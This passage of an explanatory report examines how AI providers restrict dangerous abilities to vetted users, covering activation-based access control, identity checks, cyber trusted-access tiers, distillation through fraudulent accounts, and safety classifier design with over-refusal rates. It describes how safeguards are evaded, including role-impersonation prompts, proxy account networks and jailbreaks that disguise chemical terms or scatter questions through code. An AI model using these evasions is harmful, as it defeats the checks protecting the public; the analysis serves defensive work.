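Researchers have also tried to make the model itself respond to the user's credentials. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a secret key as the credential. The developer trains the model to use all of its knowledge when the key is present and to withhold a restricted part when it is absent. An excluded user therefore has to obtain the key or find a prompt that extracts the restricted knowledge without it. That knowledge remains in the weights whether or not the key is present. Users can also easily share a key, so the provider would still need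 to tie it to an account.

Other designs put the restricted knowledge in a separate component. An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains and adds to an existing model. A company could train one adapter on its finance records and another on its medical records, and load each only for users with the matching permission. If only the adapter contains the finance records, a user without it can't extract them with any prompt.

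Jayaraman and colleagues' Permissioned LLMs (2025) follow this approach, with a separate domain for each group of records that require the same credentials. Lazier and colleagues' AC-LoRA (2025) also uses adapters. Two papers proposing rival methods criticize adapters as expensive to train and hard to manage when there are many roles or when permissions change, but AC-LoRA's title describes it as "(almost) training-free".

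Wybitul suggests building such components for dangerous knowledge. A developer would first remove virology knowledge from a model and then train a new model in which only one small module contains it. Whenever that module became active, an external program would check the user's credentials. An attacker who kept the module inactive to avoid the check would also lose access to the virology knowledge. This would be a strong defence, but it is entirely theoretical and depends on the developer confining that knowledge to one module.

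Another method leaves the knowledge in the model and changes the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same question with and without a statement of the user's permissions and compared the activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 3,584 numbers in each list, 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation in the differences.

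PERMIT adjusts the activations only along a small number of such directions. If h is the original list, a matrix R extracts its values along the chosen directions, giving z = Rh. For each permission level k, a small trained function ψₖ changes z, and the system carries the change back into the full list:

h′ = h + αRᵀ(ψₖ(z) − z)

α sets the strength of the change. If it is too low, restricted information leaks, and if it is too high, the model also loses information the user is allowed to have. A value of about 0.5 worked best in the paper's tests.

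The tests used medical administration records, with four roles and four permission levels for each. Each model received records that included details the user wasn't allowed to see. Without instructions to withhold anything, Llama 3.1 8B leaked restricted details in 96.8% of its answers. Rules in the instructions reduced this to 9.0%, and PERMIT reduced it to zero. Qwen2.5-7B leaked restricted details in 42.2% of its answers with rules in the instructions and 2.5% with PERMIT.

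The paper also reports results for attacks that told the model to pretend the user was an administrator. On Llama 3.1 8B, 14.0% of answers leaked when the rules were in the instructions, compared with 1.0% with PERMIT. The paper offers no formal guarantee and notes that stronger adaptive attacks might get past the method.

In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) control access using the model's activations, without further training. They average the activations for each department's permissions and call the result an *anchor*. When a user sends a request, the system measures how far the activations are from the anchor for that user's department. It allows the request if the distance is small and refuses it if the distance is large. For intermediate distances, it shifts the activations towards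 the user's anchor and away from the others.

Users who falsely claimed another role succeeded about 90% of the time when the model had no access rules. Rules in the instructions lowered this to 28% to 31% on the three models tested, and the anchors to 8% to 10%. Replies took 10% to 25% longer. The tests used an artificial set of company questions and models with about seven or eight billion weights. They also assumed a secure login, so they don't cover borrowed accounts.

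An attacker with a success rate near one in ten could still succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 61% chance that at least one worked. Real attempts might be less independent, but a provider using such a method would still have to notice repeated attempts and act on them.

### Leaving the ability or the data out

In the medical tests, the model received details that it had to withhold. A hospital could instead remove the restricted fields before it gives the model the record. An excluded user would then have to get past the hospital's ordinary file permissions, because no prompt can extract an address that the model never received. Labeled fields are simple to remove, but a doctor's letter is harder to divide because one sentence may contain both permitted and restricted facts.

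Removing data also doesn't stop users from working out what is missing, just as they could work out the manager's pay from the two salary averages in the earlier example. For most company records, though, removing data is the most dependable of the five designs, and it needs no new research.

An ability is much harder to remove than a document. Developers have tried *unlearning*, changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. According to Wybitul, they struggle to define an ability, trace it to particular training data and remove it without damaging other abilities. Many methods hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a later attack may recover it.

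A developer could also train separate models that each lack particular knowledge. Wybitul considers this highly resistant to attack but impractical, because a provider might have to train and maintain dozens of them. Fable 5's fallback to a weaker model has a little of the same effect at lower cost, but only for requests that a classifier flags.

Some developers weaken an ability for all users. A Bulgarian news article, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, reports that the Chinese technology companies Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. Security testers then lose the same help as criminals, unless the developer offers vetted users a fuller version.

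### Models that anyone can download

Once a provider has published a model's weights, users can undo most of these designs. A user can run the model without the provider's classifiers, replace the role rules, and delete any code that adjusts the activations. Further training can also remove the refusals the model learned, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out.

In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gave the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 as an example of a release that was later regretted. After it came out, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Its publisher eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate widely.

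Leaving an ability out is the only one of the five designs that still has an effect after users download the weights. Even then, users can try to train the ability back in without the provider knowing. A provider that wants to restrict a dangerous ability to some users therefore has to decide before release whether to publish the weights.

The Chinese company DeepSeek, which became well known for publishing its models' weights, set conditions for that decision in December 2026. AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, a Russian news article, dates the policy to 3 December. It covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. For each risk, DeepSeek compares a new model with those already available, and Inc. Russia describes three levels:

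- **L1:** The model is weaker than the best open models in that area. DeepSeek can publish the weights after its standard checks.
- **L2:** The model equals or exceeds the best open models but is weaker than the leading closed ones. Publication requires a further risk assessment and the approval of an internal ethics committee, and DeepSeek may release the model in stages.
- **L3:** The model equals or exceeds the leading closed models in at least one of the areas. DeepSeek must show that the model has a sufficient margin of safety before it publishes the weights.

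This margin is how far a model remains from certain red lines, which DeepSeek says it bases mainly on expert judgement. It differs from a classifier's safety margin. If the company can't show that a model has this margin, it may delay the release, substitute another model or limit particular abilities.

DeepSeek approves access through its website or API separately from the release of weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). A model could therefore be available on DeepSeek's servers but not as a download. The company also plans to test models intended for download with its online service's protections switched off, which is sensible because those protections don't come with the weights.

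The levels depend on what other companies' models can do, so they don't set a fixed limit on danger. If the leading open and closed models improve, an ability that counts as L3 in 2026 could count as L1 a few years later, even though it would be no less useful to an attacker. This makes some sense, because withholding a model achieves little when equally capable ones are available elsewhere. But if every developer used the same comparison, the models available to everyone could keep getting more capable without any developer judging them safe.

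DeepSeek also makes and documents the judgement internally, and the policy doesn't name any model it will withhold. According to Russian-language accounts cited by AiF, its founder Liang Wenfeng told investors in July 2026 that the company would open even its most powerful models. The new policy allows an exception to that promise, but it can't affect models that people have already downloaded.

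## Establishing which group a user belongs to

An account-level restriction depends on what the provider knows about its users, and the provider learns little from an ordinary account. A person usually gives an email address and perhaps a phone number to open one, and adds a payment card for a paid plan. Each request also carries an IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Any of these can belong to someone other than the person typing.

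| Attribute | Evidence in an ordinary account | Stronger evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | IP address, billing country | Location data from the user's device | A proxy relays requests from another country |
| Nationality or residence status | Nothing reliable | Passport, residence permit | One document seldom shows every status a person holds |
| Age | The birth date the user typed | Photo ID with a selfie | A child uses a parent's account |
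| Employer | Email domain | Business registration, an administrator who vouches for staff | Someone leaves the company or lends a login |
| Profession | The user's own description | Certificates, published work, client references | A qualified person can still have bad intentions |

A location rule is the easiest to apply, because the provider can look up the country of each IP address. A user can defeat the lookup with a proxy, a computer that relays requests so that they seem to come from elsewhere. Some rules that sound like location rules also need other evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) explains that the company doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A subsidiary in Singapore has a Singaporean IP address, so the provider would need ownership records to know that the rule excludes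 it.

### Nationality and residence status

If a provider had to exclude foreigners and relied on addresses, phone numbers and bank cards to identify them, it would admit a French student in Boston who had American versions of all three. It would also reject an American retiree in Nice whose address, phone number and bank card were French.

A user can pass Anthropic's identity check without giving any evidence of citizenship. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes the check, which the company already uses in some cases. The user photographs a government-issued passport, national identity card or driving licence and may have to take a live selfie, and a contractor called Persona processes both. American states issue driving licences to foreign residents, so a licence doesn't show that its holder is a citizen.

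US export rules exclude US citizens, lawful permanent residents (green card holders) and some protected groups, such as refugees, from the term *foreign person*. If two engineers with Brazilian passports work in Texas, one with a green card and the other with a temporary work visa, only the engineer with the visa is a foreign person. A provider that checked only passports could not distinguish between them.

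To apply the definition, the provider would need immigration documents from users who aren't US citizens and would have to check again whenever someone's status changed. It would also need other proof of citizenship from the many Americans who have no passport. A chatbot company normally has no reason to collect any of this. Anthropic described the June order as covering "foreign nationals", which in ordinary use includes green card holders, so a provider would have to know which definition applied before telling users what to upload.

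Export law also treats giving a foreign person inside the United States access to controlled technology as an export, called a *deemed export*. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company could make a deemed export if its foreign employees or contractors could use a controlled model, even indirectly through another program.

### Users behind another company

Many people use a model through their employer, and the provider may have no account for them. If a bank builds Claude into an internal tool, the requests arrive with the bank's API credentials, whether a clerk typed them or a program sent them. Greenberg Traurig therefore advised companies to work out which staff, business units and countries could reach the two models, including through coding tools and automated agents. A provider can require this by contract, but it then relies on what the customer reports.

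When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic has to connect that purchase to an organisation it has vetted. In Anthropic's programme for security professionals, an administrator enters the cloud account's ID and runs a command to prove they control the account. This identifies the account and its administrator, but not the person who types each request. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reported that OpenAI limited access through outside platforms where it could see less about users and their purposes.

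The US government has accepted a user's employer, instead of their nationality, as the basis for access. On 26 June 2026 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure. More than 100 organisations qualified, according to LB.ua's *Влада США дозволила Anthropic надати доступ до потужної ШІ-моделі Mythos 5* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The Decoder's *Anthropic gets US approval to bring back Claude Mythos 5* reports that the exception also covered foreign nationals working for those organisations and for Anthropic. A provider can enforce a list of 100 named organisations, but it depends on each of them to control who uses its login.

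### Estimating age from behaviour

A provider can also infer an attribute without asking for proof. ChatGPT uses *age prediction*, software that estimates whether an account holder is probably under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed and when the person uses it. Adults it misclassifies as teenagers can verify their age. Persona supplies both ChatGPT's biometric age verification and Anthropic's identity check, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*.

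Under this arrangement, most adults don't have to upload anything. The provider chooses how confident the software must be before it treats someone as a minor. If the provider lowers that threshold, the software identifies more teenagers but also sends more adults to the document check. Teenagers who use ChatGPT much as adults do may never face the check.

Inferring a user's group from how they use a chatbot works better for an age rule than for a nationality rule. Teenagers as a group probably use a chatbot differently from adults, but a French student in Boston may write in English, keep the same hours as American classmates and ask for help with the same coursework. Mistaking an adult for a minor also does limited harm if the adult can correct the error in a few minutes. OpenAI requires individuals to verify their identity for access to its cyber tools and refuses anyone the check shows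 to be under 18.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a service has 100 million users and a rule excludes 60 million of them. The provider checks everyone, and the check wrongly admits 0.1% of the excluded group and wrongly rejects 1% of the permitted group:

- Wrongly admitted: 60,000,000 × 0.001 = 60,000
- Wrongly rejected: 40,000,000 × 0.01 = 400,000

The service then has 39.66 million users, about one in 660 of whom should have been excluded. A stricter check might cut wrongful admissions to 0.01% of excluded people (6,000) but raise wrongful rejections to 3% of permitted people (1.2 million).

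Appeals can correct some wrong rejections, but excluded people can appeal too. If all 400,000 wrongly rejected users and 1% of the correctly rejected people appeal, the provider receives about a million appeals. A reviewer who decides 50 a day would need 20,000 working days. If reviewers wrongly accept 1% of the appeals from excluded people, they let in about 6,000 more.

How much the 60,000 matter depends on the purpose of the rule. If it protects children, each wrongly admitted child is a separate failure, so halving the number does about half as much good as reducing it to zero. If it keeps a dangerous ability from a hostile government, one account may be enough, because its owner can pass on the model's replies. An average error rate is also a poor guide to how well a check stops determined people. A check that stops 99.9% of ordinary excluded users may stop far fewer of those who buy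 stolen documents.

Providers vet small groups in depth because they can examine evidence from a few thousand security teams that they could never collect from 100 million users. They can leave everyone else with the ordinary safeguards.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic had two trusted access programmes for cybersecurity until October 2026. Project Glasswing gave Mythos models to organisations that secure critical software, and the original Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on other Claude models for vetted teams. On 6 October the company merged them into one programme with three tiers, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (Claims Journal, 2026).

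The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page that the company revises as the programme changes. *Penetration testing* means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses.

| Tier | Work it opens | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
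| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access verifies their identity with a photo ID, may have to take a selfie, and describes the security work. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access requires more evidence. A testing firm can offer accreditation from a recognised body or a recent credit in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

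Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, but it accepts an organisation's own word on some points. For example, organisations applying for Red Team Access attest that they run background checks on staff, use company-controlled devices and restrict outgoing network traffic. Employers therefore do much of the vetting of individual testers.

Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation that applies for Specialized Access. The applicant has to show it has authority to test systems such as power grids and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, because most of the defensive work fits within the lowest tier.

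Some organisations may not qualify even with good evidence. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists considerations including the risk that someone diverts the model's abilities to another use or that a government compels the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Identity documents cannot settle these judgements about what might happen after approval.

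#### What stays blocked

Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Safeguards against biological misuse also remain in place. Members of the Red Team tier still face real-time blocks on deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

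Anthropic tested the tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model attempted each challenge five times under each setting. Without membership, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

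ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model's success rate without safeguards was 67.6%, practically the same as 34 out of 50 (68%). On tasks like these, the safeguards add no protection once someone has a Red Team account, so protection depends on vetting and later monitoring. A criminal with a stolen Defense account would gain much less. Ten challenges are a small sample, though, and Anthropic ran the test itself.

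#### What members accept in return

Members have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. By default, Anthropic staff may also review exchanges that its automated systems flag. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes members as accepting closer surveillance in exchange for fewer filters. Organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos models can remain exempt. Anthropic also plans a system that would let eligible companies store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

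Membership covers work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to serve clients needs a separate approval for each service. In a *managed service*, the firm's staff use the model and give the client a finished report or repaired code. The client never sends a prompt or sees a raw reply. Anthropic has also begun to accept applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts, which would give people it has never vetted direct access to the model.

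On 30 November 2026 Anthropic extended the programme to AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud for US government work. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that verified public-sector teams could use Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 there. Approved customers can also use Mythos on material covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US export rules for military technology. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that teams must pass the verification programme and meet further conditions.

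US citizens operate Amazon's GovCloud infrastructure. Amazon can verify their citizenship because it employs them and can inspect their documents. That is a much smaller task than finding out the nationality of everyone who uses a public chatbot.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check and later added tiers for people willing to give more proof that they defend systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak. Since August it has had two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for advanced work that includes attacks on systems the customer has permission to test.

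The tiers differ greatly in how much they allow. OpenAI tested its models on sensitive requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue members, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members can use, completed 95%. Blue membership removes the filters around the general model, but the model itself still refuses most such requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse fewer of them.

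An individual who applies for OpenAI's trusted cyber access goes through a government ID check, further identity checks and an assessment of signals such as the condition of their device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes these checks, which connect a real person to an account, from the protection of the account afterwards. To protect the account, OpenAI requires a hardware security key, a small device that stores a login credential, so a thief who tricks the owner into revealing a password still can't log in.

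Applicants for GPT-5.6-Cyber must also sign legal statements confirming authorised use, according to Business Today's *OpenAI makes GPT 5.6 cyber less restricted for trusted cybersecurity researchers*. A dishonest applicant could sign one, but would find it harder to claim a misunderstanding later.

OpenAI prohibits members from reselling access, passing on other people's requests, or using their access to serve customers. When reviewing an application, it considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks, and whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely. Buying a large contract doesn't guarantee access to the specialised models.

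OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November, introduced a stronger model that the company trained to stay within the scope a researcher sets. An organisation with Red membership needs separate approval to use it and must send requests from IP addresses on an approved list, so a stolen credential would not work from an unlisted network.

Providers can also make mistakes in vetting. OpenAI removed some individual Blue members after it corrected a technical fault in its verification process. Those members had to apply again under the current rules and were not guaranteed to regain access.

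### Fraudulent and shared accounts

The best public evidence of evasion concerns distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek and MiniMax, among others, of training their models on replies from Claude, which they weren't allowed to use. It wrote that they reached Claude through commercial proxy services that resell access to American models. These services use what Anthropic calls "hydra cluster" networks to spread requests over many fraudulent accounts, some with Anthropic and some with cloud companies.

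One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated ones, according to the software vendor Gaugr, which summarises Anthropic's description. Mixing the requests makes each account look more like an ordinary customer's and therefore harder to detect. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

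In June Anthropic reported a larger case in a letter to US senators and White House officials, which Eastland described for Bloomberg in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*. Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 13 a day if they continued for three months. Many honest programmers would send more than that, so a limit on each account's use would not have stopped the campaign.

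Anthropic said it traced the February campaigns to particular companies by comparing IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure (The Hacker News, 2026). These methods can link accounts under different names. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also share information about distillation attempts, which could help when a network banned by one moves to another. The accusations come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping its rivals. Alibaba had no comment.

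The campaigns are evidence about ordinary accounts, most of which never face a document check. If each of the 25,000 accounts had required a passport and a live selfie, the operators would have needed about as many willing people or convincing forgeries. That would have cost more, though a reseller might still have paid real people to verify accounts. A vetted business customer could also give others access without creating a false identity.

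Sharing is harder to prevent because the person who logs in is genuine. Anthropic counts the users in its higher tiers. If an organisation using the API console exceeds the limit, all of that organisation's workspaces lose the special access until the number falls. API keys are a particular risk because anyone who copies one can use it. Defense members can use keys that expire within seven days, but from 15 December 2026 they can't use any. Organisations in the two higher tiers must already turn keys off.

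These measures help against theft and careless sharing, but they do little to stop an approved tester from typing a friend's questions at a company computer. To detect that, Anthropic would have to compare the requests with the work described in the organisation's application, which is one use for the data members agree to let it keep.

### Objections to vetting

Privacy is the objection that affects the most people. When Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026, Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* pointed out that Persona would collect templates of their facial geometry, which count as biometric data. People can't change their faces after a leak as they would a password. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* noted that the company hadn't specified which uses would trigger the check,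 so users couldn't easily tell how to avoid it.

Anthropic replies that it asks only for the information it needs and doesn't train models on it. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic doesn't share the data for marketing, but it will disclose it when the law requires. That exception matters to users who worry more about governments than about data theft. In June OpenAI gave the US authorities details of the partners it had vetted for GPT-5.6, according to LB.ua.

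The best answer to the objection is to check only people who want sensitive abilities, which reduces the number affected. That can't help with a rule like the June order, which applied to whole models. To enforce that order user by user, a provider would have to check every user, including the Americans it was allowed to serve.

Independent researchers complain that individuals can't get Red Team Access however good their record, even though much security research involves the exploit work that this tier allows. Registering a company might help, but a small firm without a CVE credit or an accreditation needs at least two certified testers. OpenAI's programme isn't available in every region, and its support staff can't override a failed verification.

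Some security researchers say that even the limits on Blue members put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the protections removed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays this criticism from TechCrunch. Delay can also do harm in an emergency. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that staff could not use frontier models while responding to the attack on Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. He thought Daybreak Blue solved that problem.

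The providers reply that most defensive work doesn't need the higher tiers. Anyone can use the public Claude models to review code or repair known flaws, and individuals can apply for Defense Access, where the target is a decision within two days. Anthropic wrote in one version of its help page that it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake and was working to reduce such mistakes. Applicants can reapply after seven days.

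Providers also have a security reason to favour organisations. Unlike most lone researchers, a company can supply managed devices and background checks, and it has a contract and a reputation to lose. But Anthropic's own test suggests that this severely limits researchers who do offensive security work, since Defense Access blocked 46 of the 50 attempts. A provider could narrow the gap by letting individuals work inside a computer environment it controls and monitors. It would then rely less on employers, but would have to pay for the supervision itself.

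Vetting also concentrates powerful tools in organisations that are already strong. Many of the organisations approved for Mythos 5 in June were in the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. A small hospital may face the same attackers but have no security team that can pass the checks. A foreign company may worry that the US government has a say in approving the highest tier.

In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services, in the United States and elsewhere. Subsidies help hospitals that can't afford the service, but they don't help researchers whom the rules exclude. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible in other countries.

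People without access to the model can still benefit when others use it to find software flaws, but only once those flaws are repaired. A repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. Some of the Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, but they counted the flaws themselves, and unwire.hk notes that Anthropic hasn't published what share has been repaired.

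## Building safeguards for the version open to everyone

Most users never join a trusted access programme and use the public version of a model, so the provider has to decide what to withhold from them based on the text of their conversations. To build this capability-level restriction, the provider writes down what it will allow and block, generates examples of both, trains classifiers on them and sets a threshold for blocking. It also chooses what happens after a block and how to monitor use afterwards.

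### Writing the rules

Anthropic published its method in *Constitutional Classifiers* in January 2025. Perez and Sharma call the written rules a *constitution*. One of their constitutions covers chemical weapons. Its harmful part lists topics such as acquiring, producing and weaponising the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its harmless part is much longer and includes the chemistry of cooking, batteries and school laboratory work. They describe this part as essential to keep the classifier from blocking too much.

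The harmless part also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID or running a phishing scam. The classifier is only meant to detect chemical weapons requests, so other safeguards have to deal with those crimes.

For Fable 5, Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories, largely by comparing how much the help would benefit attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
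|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a water supply, stealing data | Block all requests |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better control who gets this help |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
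| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

The prohibited category includes some work that defenders do regularly, such as evading antivirus software to test it. Anthropic still prohibits this work because it can do great harm and is common in real attacks.

Some of the distinctions are subtle. For example, taking malware apart to see how it works is benign, but debugging it is prohibited. Both requests might contain the same code, so the classifier has to tell them apart by what the user wants done with it.

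Anthropic relaxed these rules in September. *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the new public model could look for software flaws. Penetration testing, writing exploits and searching compiled programs for flaws still go to a weaker model. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of that reduction comes from allowing work that the old rules blocked, so the figure doesn't show how much more accurate the classifiers became.

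### Generating examples and training the classifiers

A classifier needs many examples of each category, and few real users ask for help with chemical weapons. Perez and Sharma therefore generated the examples with a *helpful-only* model, one trained to assist with requests but not trained to refuse harmful ones. The model wrote requests for each category in the constitution, followed by harmful and harmless replies. Another model removed any refusals.

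They then translated and paraphrased the examples, rewrote them using known jailbreak techniques, and had a model invent new attacks. They also added ordinary harmless requests from contractors. When the provider changes the constitution, it can repeat the process without waiting for new kinds of misuse to appear in its traffic.

The input and output classifiers in the 2025 design are both language models that Anthropic fine-tuned for this task. The input classifier's training covers attempts to agree on a code with the model. Glukhov and colleagues used this trick to argue against filters that read only outputs.

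After each *token* (a word or part of a word) in the reply, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the system stops the reply. The user may already have read the earlier part, so the classifier has to detect a harmful reply before it is finished.

During training, the classifier's score after t tokens is:

pₜ = (1 − ω)sₜ + ω max(s₁, …, sₜ)

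Here sₜ is the estimate after token t, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. At first the classifier gets feedback on its estimate at every token, which keeps training stable. Later its score is the highest estimate so far, which matches how the system is used, where a single estimate above the threshold ends the reply. In a test on 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, the system stopped 117 only after harmful information had appeared.

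### Setting the threshold

The provider sets the score at which the system blocks an exchange. Perez and Sharma tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives within set limits. One limit allowed the classifiers to raise the rate of wrongful refusals by at most 0.5 percentage points on the longer conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

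An earlier prototype shows why the researchers needed such limits. They designed it to resist attacks even if it produced many false positives, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. They then improved it by expanding the harmless part of the constitution and adjusting the thresholds. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

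The improved version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Most of the added cost came from reading prompts, because an average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input, including any documents the user supplied, and only about 600 tokens of output. Larger classifiers caught more attacks in the paper's tests but would have cost more.

### The current design

The 2025 output classifier couldn't see the prompt, and attackers exploited this. They could tell the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", for instance, so that the reply seemed harmless on its own. They also got past the input classifier by scattering the words of a harmful question through a computer program and asking the model to reassemble them.

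These attacks also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker therefore gets worse help, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find another that weakens the model's answers less.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Perez and Sharma replaced the separate checks with an *exchange classifier*, which judges the reply together with the prompt. This increased the compute the safeguard needed by about 50%. To reduce it, they added a lightweight detector that screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to the more accurate classifier. Many false alarms from the detector are acceptable because each one only leads to a second check.

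In the final version, the cheap detector is a linear probe. The model already computes a list of activations, h, for each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

z = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The weights w and the constant b come from training. The probe averages z over recent tokens so that a single odd word doesn't raise an alarm. It needs very little computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the paper estimates that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

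If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, checks the exchange. The system then combines their scores:

z(final) = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier)

Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. The table compares the designs, with the compute used by the older pair of classifiers set at 100.

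| Design | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final design uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and about one-twenty-ninth as much as the older pair. If the older pair still added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, the new design would add less than 1%. This estimate is rough because Anthropic has changed both the classifiers and the models they protect since 2025.

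To measure false positives, Anthropic ran the final design on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 and recorded what it would have refused. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic for a second check, and the system flagged 0.05%. The paper compares this with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but a newer version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement didn't come from the new design. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so scientists may see more false positives than the average user.

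### How a safety margin weakens jailbreaks

The larger safety margin that Anthropic set for Fable 5 catches more harmful requests, and it also limits what users gain from many jailbreaks.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and nearly all harmful requests score above 80. A provider could block only requests that score 80 or more. If it instead blocks all requests that score 50 or more, the requests between 50 and 80 form the safety margin.

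A user then finds a way of wording requests that lowers their scores by 20 points. A request to scan a public website drops from 65 to 45 and gets through, but it was probably harmless anyway. A request to write ransomware drops from 90 to 70 and stays blocked, though it would have got through if the threshold had been 80.

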